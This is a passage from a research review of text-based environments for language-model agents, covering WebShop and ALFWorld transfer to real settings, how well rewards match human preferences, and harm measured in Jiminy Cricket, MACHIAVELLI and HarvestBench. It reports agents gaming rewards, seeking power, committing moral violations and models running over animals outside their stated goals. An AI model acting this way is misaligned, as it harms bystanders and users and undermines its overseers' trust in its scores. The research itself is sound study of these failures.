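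The remaining 3 and 9 points should reflect differences between the text world and the 3D one, such as objects that are too big for a receptacle. Shridhar and colleagues also blame misdetections and collisions, but these are hard to reconcile with perfect perception and teleportation. Some of the gap may also be luck that did not carry over, because the text scores come from the best of eight training runs.

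The gap is much larger than average for some chores. The agent trained only to cool things and put them away completed 91% of the unseen games in text, 27% in 3D with perfect perception and control, and 19% in 3D without them. For heating, the figures were 83%, 60% and 16%. Most of the loss on cooling tasks therefore came from the move from text to 3D, and most of the loss on heating tasks came from perception and control. There were only 21 cooling games and 23 heating games, but differences of this size are too large to be chance.

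Training in text still had advantages. With perfect perception and control, an agent trained for 50,000 episodes in text completed 34.3% of tasks in unseen 3D rooms, compared with 23.1% for one trained in 3D from the start. In seen rooms, the agent trained in 3D did better, completing 33.6% of tasks compared with 27.1%. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that text lets an agent learn the task without the distraction of physical failures. These figures are the highest success rates on each split, and the gap in unseen rooms is barely larger than chance would produce.

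BUTLER learned by imitation in 2020, and object detectors have improved since, so its results are not direct evidence about a language model that GRPO has trained to 95% success in text. But a text score does not measure perception or movement, which were the main obstacles for BUTLER. The 3D rooms are also simulated, so even the bottom row does not measure housework in a real home.

### WebShop's agents on Amazon and eBay

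The 2022 WebShop paper tested its agents on real shopping sites, again without further training. Three agents attempted 100 of the test requests on Amazon and eBay, and their chosen products were scored by hand with WebShop's formula. Crowdworkers did the same tasks. Each cell gives the task score, then the success rate.

| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (buy the first result) | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
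| Imitation | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The trained agents did about as well on Amazon as in WebShop, the simulated shop, and somewhat worse on eBay. People also did much worse on eBay, so the site was probably harder. It didn't sell some of the requested products, such as certain foods, and its search engine sometimes returned no results for a long query. The fixed rule succeeded twice as often on Amazon as in WebShop, probably because Amazon's search engine is better.

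The side effects of reinforcement learning seen in WebShop also appeared on the real sites. On both Amazon and eBay, reinforcement learning raised the task score but not the success rate, and the agent chose options less accurately than the one trained only to imitate people. Its option score was 47.0 on Amazon and 39.5 on eBay, compared with 53.7 and 52.3 for the imitation agent.

However, 100 requests were too few to detect a moderate drop, since a success rate of 25% has an approximate 95% range of 16% to 34%. People judged the purchases on Amazon and eBay, while a program that gives less credit for near-matches judged those in WebShop, so some of the apparent agreement may come from the human judges' more generous scoring.

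The agents also saw each page only after a program had downloaded it, extracted the title, price and options, and rebuilt it in WebShop's format with WebShop's buttons. The program then translated the agent's choice into a web address. Agents searched and opened products on the live site, and selected options and clicked "Buy Now" only inside the program. This was a sensible precaution, but it left out carts, logins, payment, delivery and pop-ups. The test therefore measures transfer to real products and search engines, but not to real web pages. It also predates the language-model agents that researchers now train on WebShop.

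*Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop from 37% to over 85%. WebShop is a simulated shop, so this result isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that such models can cope with real-world environments.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

A recent comparison suggests that an agent's performance in a simulated shop can be a good predictor of its performance in a real one if the simulation is a close copy. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built copies of three live online shops, keeping the real product data and site structure. GPT-5 attempted matching tasks on each shop and its copy, three times each, and succeeded in 72.7% of attempts on the live sites and 72.4% on the copies. Across seven types of task, success rates on the live sites and the copies had a correlation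 of 0.954.

That correlation covers only one model and seven task types. It shows that tasks that were hard for GPT-5 on the live sites were also hard on the copies, but it doesn't show whether the copies would rank many agents correctly. The totals are nearly equal partly because differences between tasks cancel out. GPT-5 found the returns policy in 44.4% of attempts on the live sites and 66.7% on the copies, where the policy pages were shorter, but it did slightly worse on long tasks on the copies.

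In 26.8% of matched pairs of runs, the agent succeeded in one version and failed in the other. Some of these differences are ordinary variation, since an agent can succeed and then fail at the same task in the same shop. If the outcomes had been unrelated, about 40% of pairs would have differed. WebShop has four simple page types and wasn't built as a copy of any particular site's layout, so this result can't be applied to its scores.

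Real customers add another difficulty, because they don't always state every requirement at the start. *ShopSimulator* (2026), a Chinese shopping environment with personal preferences and conversations over several turns, found that even strong models were far from reliable. Simulating customers also introduces errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of such tests, changing the simulated user shifted agents' success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points.

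For office and programming work, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared benchmark gains with changes in people's ratings of software agents. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation was 0.66 when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −0.11 when GPT-5 replaced Claude 4 Sonnet. With only seven points, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The two measures did move in the same direction for writing tests and for administrative tasks. The paper names none of the five text environments among its benchmarks, so its evidence about them is indirect.

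*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 benchmarks and found that a single common factor explained most of the variation in scores. A model that is better at one kind of agent task is usually better at others. If text environments follow the same pattern, a general-purpose model's score on them should help to predict its results elsewhere, even if the environments are unrealistic.

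Training on a benchmark can raise an agent's score there without improving its performance in other environments. Training on ALFWorld raised the success rate of Liu, Guan and colleagues' model B by 60.6 points on that benchmark but lowered it in all three other environments. A trained agent's 82% on ALFWorld therefore can't be interpreted the same way as 82% from a model that never trained on it.

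Robotics researchers check such links by running the same agents in simulation and in reality. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites one simulator whose results had a correlation of 0.989 with real results across eight robot policies. Another reached 0.86 but underestimated how often the robots would succeed, so a simulator can rank policies correctly while misjudging their success rates. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) substitutes a simulated score for real performance only once it agrees with real trials.

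A comparable test for WebShop would give several agents the same requests in the simulated shop and on an unmodified live site. It would need to include agents trained on WebShop as well as general-purpose models, because training could raise WebShop scores without improving live-site performance, and a correlation found among the general-purpose models could then disappear.

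## Rewards and human preferences

An agent that does equally well in a simulated shop and a real one could still buy things its user doesn't want. A success rate measures how well an agent serves people only if three premises hold:

1. The reward checks what the instruction says.
2. The instruction says what the person wants.
3. The person does not mind how the agent reached the result.

A reward can differ from a person's preference even when the agent does no reward hacking. If someone asks for waterproof shoes, for example, the reward might give no credit for a pair described as "rainproof". The person might hate red but not mention it, or the agent might order two wrong pairs before it buys the right one.

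### What WebShop's reward checks

WebShop's reward depends only on the product's type and price and the attributes and options that the worker ticked, so an agent can usually ignore any other detail in the request and still earn the full reward.

Yao and colleagues manually rescored purchases made by average workers and by experts. For the average workers, the program's scores correlated with the manual scores at 0.856, and the two averages were close (74.9 and 76.3). For the experts, the correlation was 0.773, and the program's average was 8.4 points lower than the manual average. The reward therefore undervalues the experts' purchases more, perhaps because experts more often find suitable products that the seller describes in different words.

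The guide for human shoppers includes an example with blue ankle socks. One listing offers blue as an option. Another has a photo of blue socks, but the colour isn't in the text. Under the guide, workers should not count the second listing as a match, although most people buying socks would look at the photo.

The reward can also be too high, because the attributes come from the sellers' own titles and descriptions. A shoe counts as waterproof if the seller describes it that way, whether or not it keeps water out.

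WebShop rightly accepts products other than the one the worker saw. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a newer shopping benchmark, there were 17 cases where GPT-5.4 chose a product other than the target and a language-model judge accepted it. A recheck of all 161 requirements in those cases, confirmed by hand, found that every product was a valid alternative, so accepting only the target would have rejected valid choices.

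### What the request leaves out

In WebShop, workers described products they were shown, not products they wanted, so that an assistant could find them. The hidden attributes stand in for a shopper's wishes, but they cover only details that the listing mentions and the worker chose to include.

A real shopper usually has preferences among products that all meet the request. If the limit is 90 dollars, suitable shoes at 45 and 89 dollars both earn a reward of 1. An agent could therefore always pick the more expensive shoe without losing reward, although most people would want to know about the cheaper one.

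This indifference also leaves room for sellers to influence the choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) points out that WebShop measures whether agents complete the task, not how seller-controlled content changes what they choose. It cites work in which changing only an item's title increased its exposure in recommendation systems built on language models, while overall recommendation performance hardly changed. A seller could gain in the same way from a WebShop agent, as long as the product met the listed requirements.

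WebShop also has no reward for deciding not to buy. Its original formula usually gives some reward for buying a poor match but none for buying nothing. The all-or-nothing reward now common in training gives zero for both, so an agent gains nothing by declining a bad purchase. Real shoppers often leave without buying. *A Cue's Hidden Price* describes a benchmark built from 31,865 real shopping sessions, on which prompted language models tended to buy more than the shoppers had. The best of these models correctly predicted the shopper's next action only 11.86% of the time.

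*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's shopping choices with those of language-model agents. Forty people each completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant. An agent given each person's background then repeated the tasks in that person's role. The agents matched the people well on whether to buy at all, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement), but only about 2% of the pairs of person and agent chose the same product.

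That figure needs a baseline, because two people with similar tastes would also rarely pick the same item from a shop as large as Amazon. A different choice may be just as welcome. Still, the study shows that even when an agent finishes the task and makes the right decision about buying, the person may not have wanted the product it chose.

### Trained agents and WebShop's human experts

Several training methods published in 2026 brought small models to about 79% success on WebShop, compared with 59.6% for the human experts. Part of this advantage is probably real, because agents don't get impatient as some of the human shoppers did, but their higher success rate doesn't show that they are better shoppers.

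One reason is that the agents had far more practice with the scoring rule. A typical training run has 19,200 episodes, each followed by a reward. The human shoppers qualified by completing five examples, though they also received written tips and saw their score after each purchase. People took an average of 815 seconds per task when they shopped on Amazon, and at that speed one person would need more than 4,300 hours to complete 19,200 tasks.

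Such practice can teach an agent which wording the program credits, which would raise its score without making its purchases any more useful. The manual rescoring suggests how much wording could matter. Scored by hand, the sample of expert purchases averaged 89.9. The larger agent in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* has an average task score of 90.3 from the program, well above the experts' 82.1 but almost the same as their manual score. Manual scoring would probably raise the agent's score too, though perhaps by less if the agent had learned to prefer products whose descriptions match the hidden attributes word for word.

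The human and agent tests also differed. The human figure covers all 500 test requests but comes from only five experts. Including the three other workers who took part lowers the success rate to 50.0%. Many of the agents' results come from fewer tasks and sometimes a smaller catalogue. The agents' limit of 15 steps puts them at a disadvantage, since one expert session ran to 114 pages.

A direct test would show shoppers two purchases for the same request, one by a trained agent and one by a human expert, without revealing which was which. No such study of WebShop seems to have been published.

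### Harm in the Jiminy Cricket games

None of the five environments subtracts points for most side effects. An ALFWorld agent that leaves every drawer open while looking for a mug earns the same reward of 1 as one that closes them. Researchers have labelled harmful actions in text games to measure how agents behave while pursuing rewards.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) added moral labels to 25 Infocom adventures, including the *Zork* trilogy, and ran the games through Jericho's interface. A group of students learned the language the games were written in and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked each morally significant event as good or bad, as affecting the agent or others, and with a severity from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1.

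The labels record whether an action has a bad aspect, even if something else might justify it. They cover events that at least one of several ethical traditions would consider significant. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that moral norms vary between cultures and over time, so the labels record possible harm broadly and don't settle whether each act was wrong overall.

"What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?" found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs of text adventure games were immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard but not for helping an old man.

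The main agent in "What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?" combined a small language model, which suggested commands, with DRRN, which learned their values by reinforcement learning. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, served as an "artificial conscience". It received each proposed action as a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp." If it rated the action as immoral, the program subtracted 10 from the action's estimated value, which in effect banned it.

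The harm score below adds up the severity of an agent's harmful acts towards others in an episode.

| Player | Harm score | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained for reward | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Trained with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Trained with the true labels as conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience reduced harm by 39% and barely lowered the agents' scores. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its tables. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that agents can behave more morally without doing worse at the game.

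That was true of agents that earned less than 4% of the points and so had few rewards to lose. The walkthroughs avoid most unnecessary harm and still score 14.12 for harm, which suggests that finishing these games requires a good deal of it. A capable agent with the same ban would have to give up the points that depend on harm. The table also gives only weak evidence that seeking rewards makes agents harmful, since the trained agent did 14% more harm than the random one.

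### MACHIAVELLI and the cost of restraint

MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses 134 interactive stories in which the player picks from a list of actions. Its labels cover wrongdoing (such as deception and killing), loss of well-being for other characters, and gains in power (including money and social influence). *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels used for scoring as the combined judgements of a set of experts.

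Some labels are doubtful. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives an example in which taking an afternoon nap is labeled as power-seeking and pretending to be a rich guest is not. Pretending belongs under deception, a separate category, but it is hard to see how the nap increases anyone's power.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained a DRRN agent on each of ten games and compared several ways to restrain it. The random agent's average is 100 for both violations and power.

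| Agent | Points earned | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Restrained after training, half weight | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Restrained after training, full weight | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |

Here the reward-trained agent committed 62% more violations than the random agent. These agents earned a larger share of the available points than those in the Jiminy Cricket games, which may be why the conflict between earning points and avoiding harm is easier to see.

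The conscience used in training removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations for a loss of two percentage points. Restraint after training works differently. A classifier estimates how likely each action is to involve a particular kind of harm, and the program mixes its preferences with the agent's:

π(*a*) = (1 − α) *P*_agent(*a*) + α *P*_classifier(*a*).

With α at 0.5, both have equal weight. With α at 1, only the classifier determines the agent's actions, and the agent earns no more points than random play. Mujtaba and colleagues stress that this method needs no retraining and can target one kind of harm at a time. For example, a classifier aimed at killing cut killings to about half the level of random play. But the conscience used in training gave a better trade-off between total violations and points.

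Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest. In Mujtaba and colleagues' study, the prompted language model, LLaMA 2 7B, earned 12.8% of the points, hardly better than chance. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that restraining an agent in one MACHIAVELLI game cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% while keeping 76% of the reward.

### Side effects in current models

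The clearest evidence on newer models comes from another text environment, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which nine language models drove tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without penalty, swerve, or take a longer route. Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel from a starting supply of about 200, and no tractor ran out.

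In one version, the instructions listed the harvest, teamwork and acting morally as the basis for the models' score, and did not mention animals. The share of encounters in which a model killed the animal ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. Six of the models reasoned before answering, and five of those stayed below 6%. When the instructions left out morality in the other version, all six killed more than 84% of the animals they met.

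The models gained very little by killing animals. GPT-5.6 Terra brought in the best harvest under the moral instructions and killed only three. All nine models avoided nearly all the rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls. The harm seems to come less from a hard choice between animals and corn than from treating anything outside the stated goals as unimportant, even things a farmer would expect without asking, such as keeping the pigs alive.

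Four added lines about how the tractor works were also enough to weaken the moral instruction, raising Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect.

The experiment is a limited guide to how models would operate real machinery. The instructions point out that driving over an animal carries no penalty, which a model could read as permission, and some models may have treated the task as a game despite being told to act as though it were real. Brazilek and colleagues prompted finished models and did not train them on the harvest task. Their results show how a stated goal can affect a model's behavior, but the effect of training a current model on such a reward remains to be measured.

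### Preference training without human judges

Some training methods for these environments use the word "preference", which can suggest that people chose between the agent's attempts. Often nobody did. In exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, tested on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, the environment's reward makes the choice:

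1. The model learns by imitation from expert episodes.
2. It attempts each training task once.
3. A program compares the final reward of the attempt with that of the expert episode and labels the higher one "preferred". If both succeed, it discards the pair.
4. Training makes the preferred episode more probable relative to the other, and the cycle can repeat.

The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization, a method developed for human choices between two answers. For a preferred episode *w* and a rejected episode *l*, it minimises

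−log σ(β [Δ(*w*) − Δ(*l*)]),

where Δ is the change in an episode's log-probability since the start of the round, β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula contains no human judgement, and it doesn't even contain the size of the reward gap. A purchase worth 1 beats one worth 0.75 in exactly the same way as it beats one worth 0.

Training Llama-2-7B with ETO instead of imitation alone raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop, from 53.0 to 65.0 on ScienceWorld's unseen variations and from 67.2 to 72.4 in ALFWorld's unseen rooms. These gains show that the agent got better at earning the reward, but they aren't separate evidence that people prefer its behaviour, because all the labels came from the reward.

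The pairs that ETO discards are also where human judges could add the most. If two agents both put a clean mug on the shelf and one leaves the tap running, the reward is equal but a person would have a clear preference. (ALFWorld doesn't simulate running taps, which is part of the problem.)

*Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi et al., 2024) uses real human feedback to train agents on the Jiminy Cricket games. It reports that a small amount of feedback improved task performance and reduced immoral behaviour in a variety of games, and that the method could adapt to different people's values.

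### How people judge agents' attempts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of automatic rewards with human judgement, though it uses web tasks outside WebShop. It contains 1,302 attempts by four language models on five benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, then recorded whether the agent had achieved the goal, risked side effects or got stuck repeating actions.

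The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes counted under the benchmarks' own rules, but only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful met those rules. Most of the errors came from the rules being too strict, as with WebShop's reward.

Language-model judges made the opposite mistake, passing attempts that experts considered failures. The best of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested recognised 83.1% of the successes, but experts agreed that only 69.8% of the attempts it passed had succeeded. Side effects were much harder to detect. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts agreed at most 7.2% of the time. These judges are old by current standards, but the result suggests that adding a "no side effects" check to a reward is harder than checking the outcome.

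Other researchers have asked people to judge more than whether an attempt succeeded. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, marked bad actions in successful attempts and good actions in failed ones. For *OSReward* (2026), people graded successful attempts again on how well the actions fitted the user's intent and how few steps the agent wasted. The instructions for *PADMÉ* (2026) warn annotators that a conversation can fail the task and still be better on the quality they are judging.

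People can agree fairly closely in such judgements. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators chose the better of two attempts, and their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *AdaptArena* (2026), two people judged whether an agent had followed a user's stated preference and reached 0.93.

Annotators can agree closely without knowing what the user wanted. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, they followed written criteria, and in *AdaptArena*, they were the paper's own authors, working from a description of the preference. Both studies measure how consistently people can apply a description, but not whether it captures everything the user cares about.

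### The case for automatic rewards

Human ratings also contain errors. In AgentRewardBench, two annotators gave the same success rating to 89.3% of the attempts they both reviewed. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed 88.4% of the time. About half of those attempts succeeded, so people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

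Discussion can settle such disagreements, but annotators can also make the same mistake. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 attempts from AgentRewardBench and found 8 false positives among the human labels. In one, the task was to find an item with a picture of a desktop screenshot, but the agent had found a phone screenshot. The sample is small and relies on one person's judgment, but it shows that a reward can disagree with a human label because the label is wrong.

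A scoring program takes little compute and gives the same purchase the same score every time, which makes experiments repeatable. It also scores only the outcome, so an agent can't improve its score by writing a convincing account of what it did, whereas a person or a language model that reads the agent's reasoning might be persuaded by it. In WebShop, an exaggerated product description can still earn credit, but the agent doesn't write those descriptions.

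These advantages make automatic rewards hard to replace for training, but they matter less for a final evaluation, where researchers can afford a few hundred human judgements. Researchers could start with pairs of WebShop purchases that both earned a reward of 1. They could show shoppers the products with their prices, photos and reviews, and count how often people clearly prefer one to the other.
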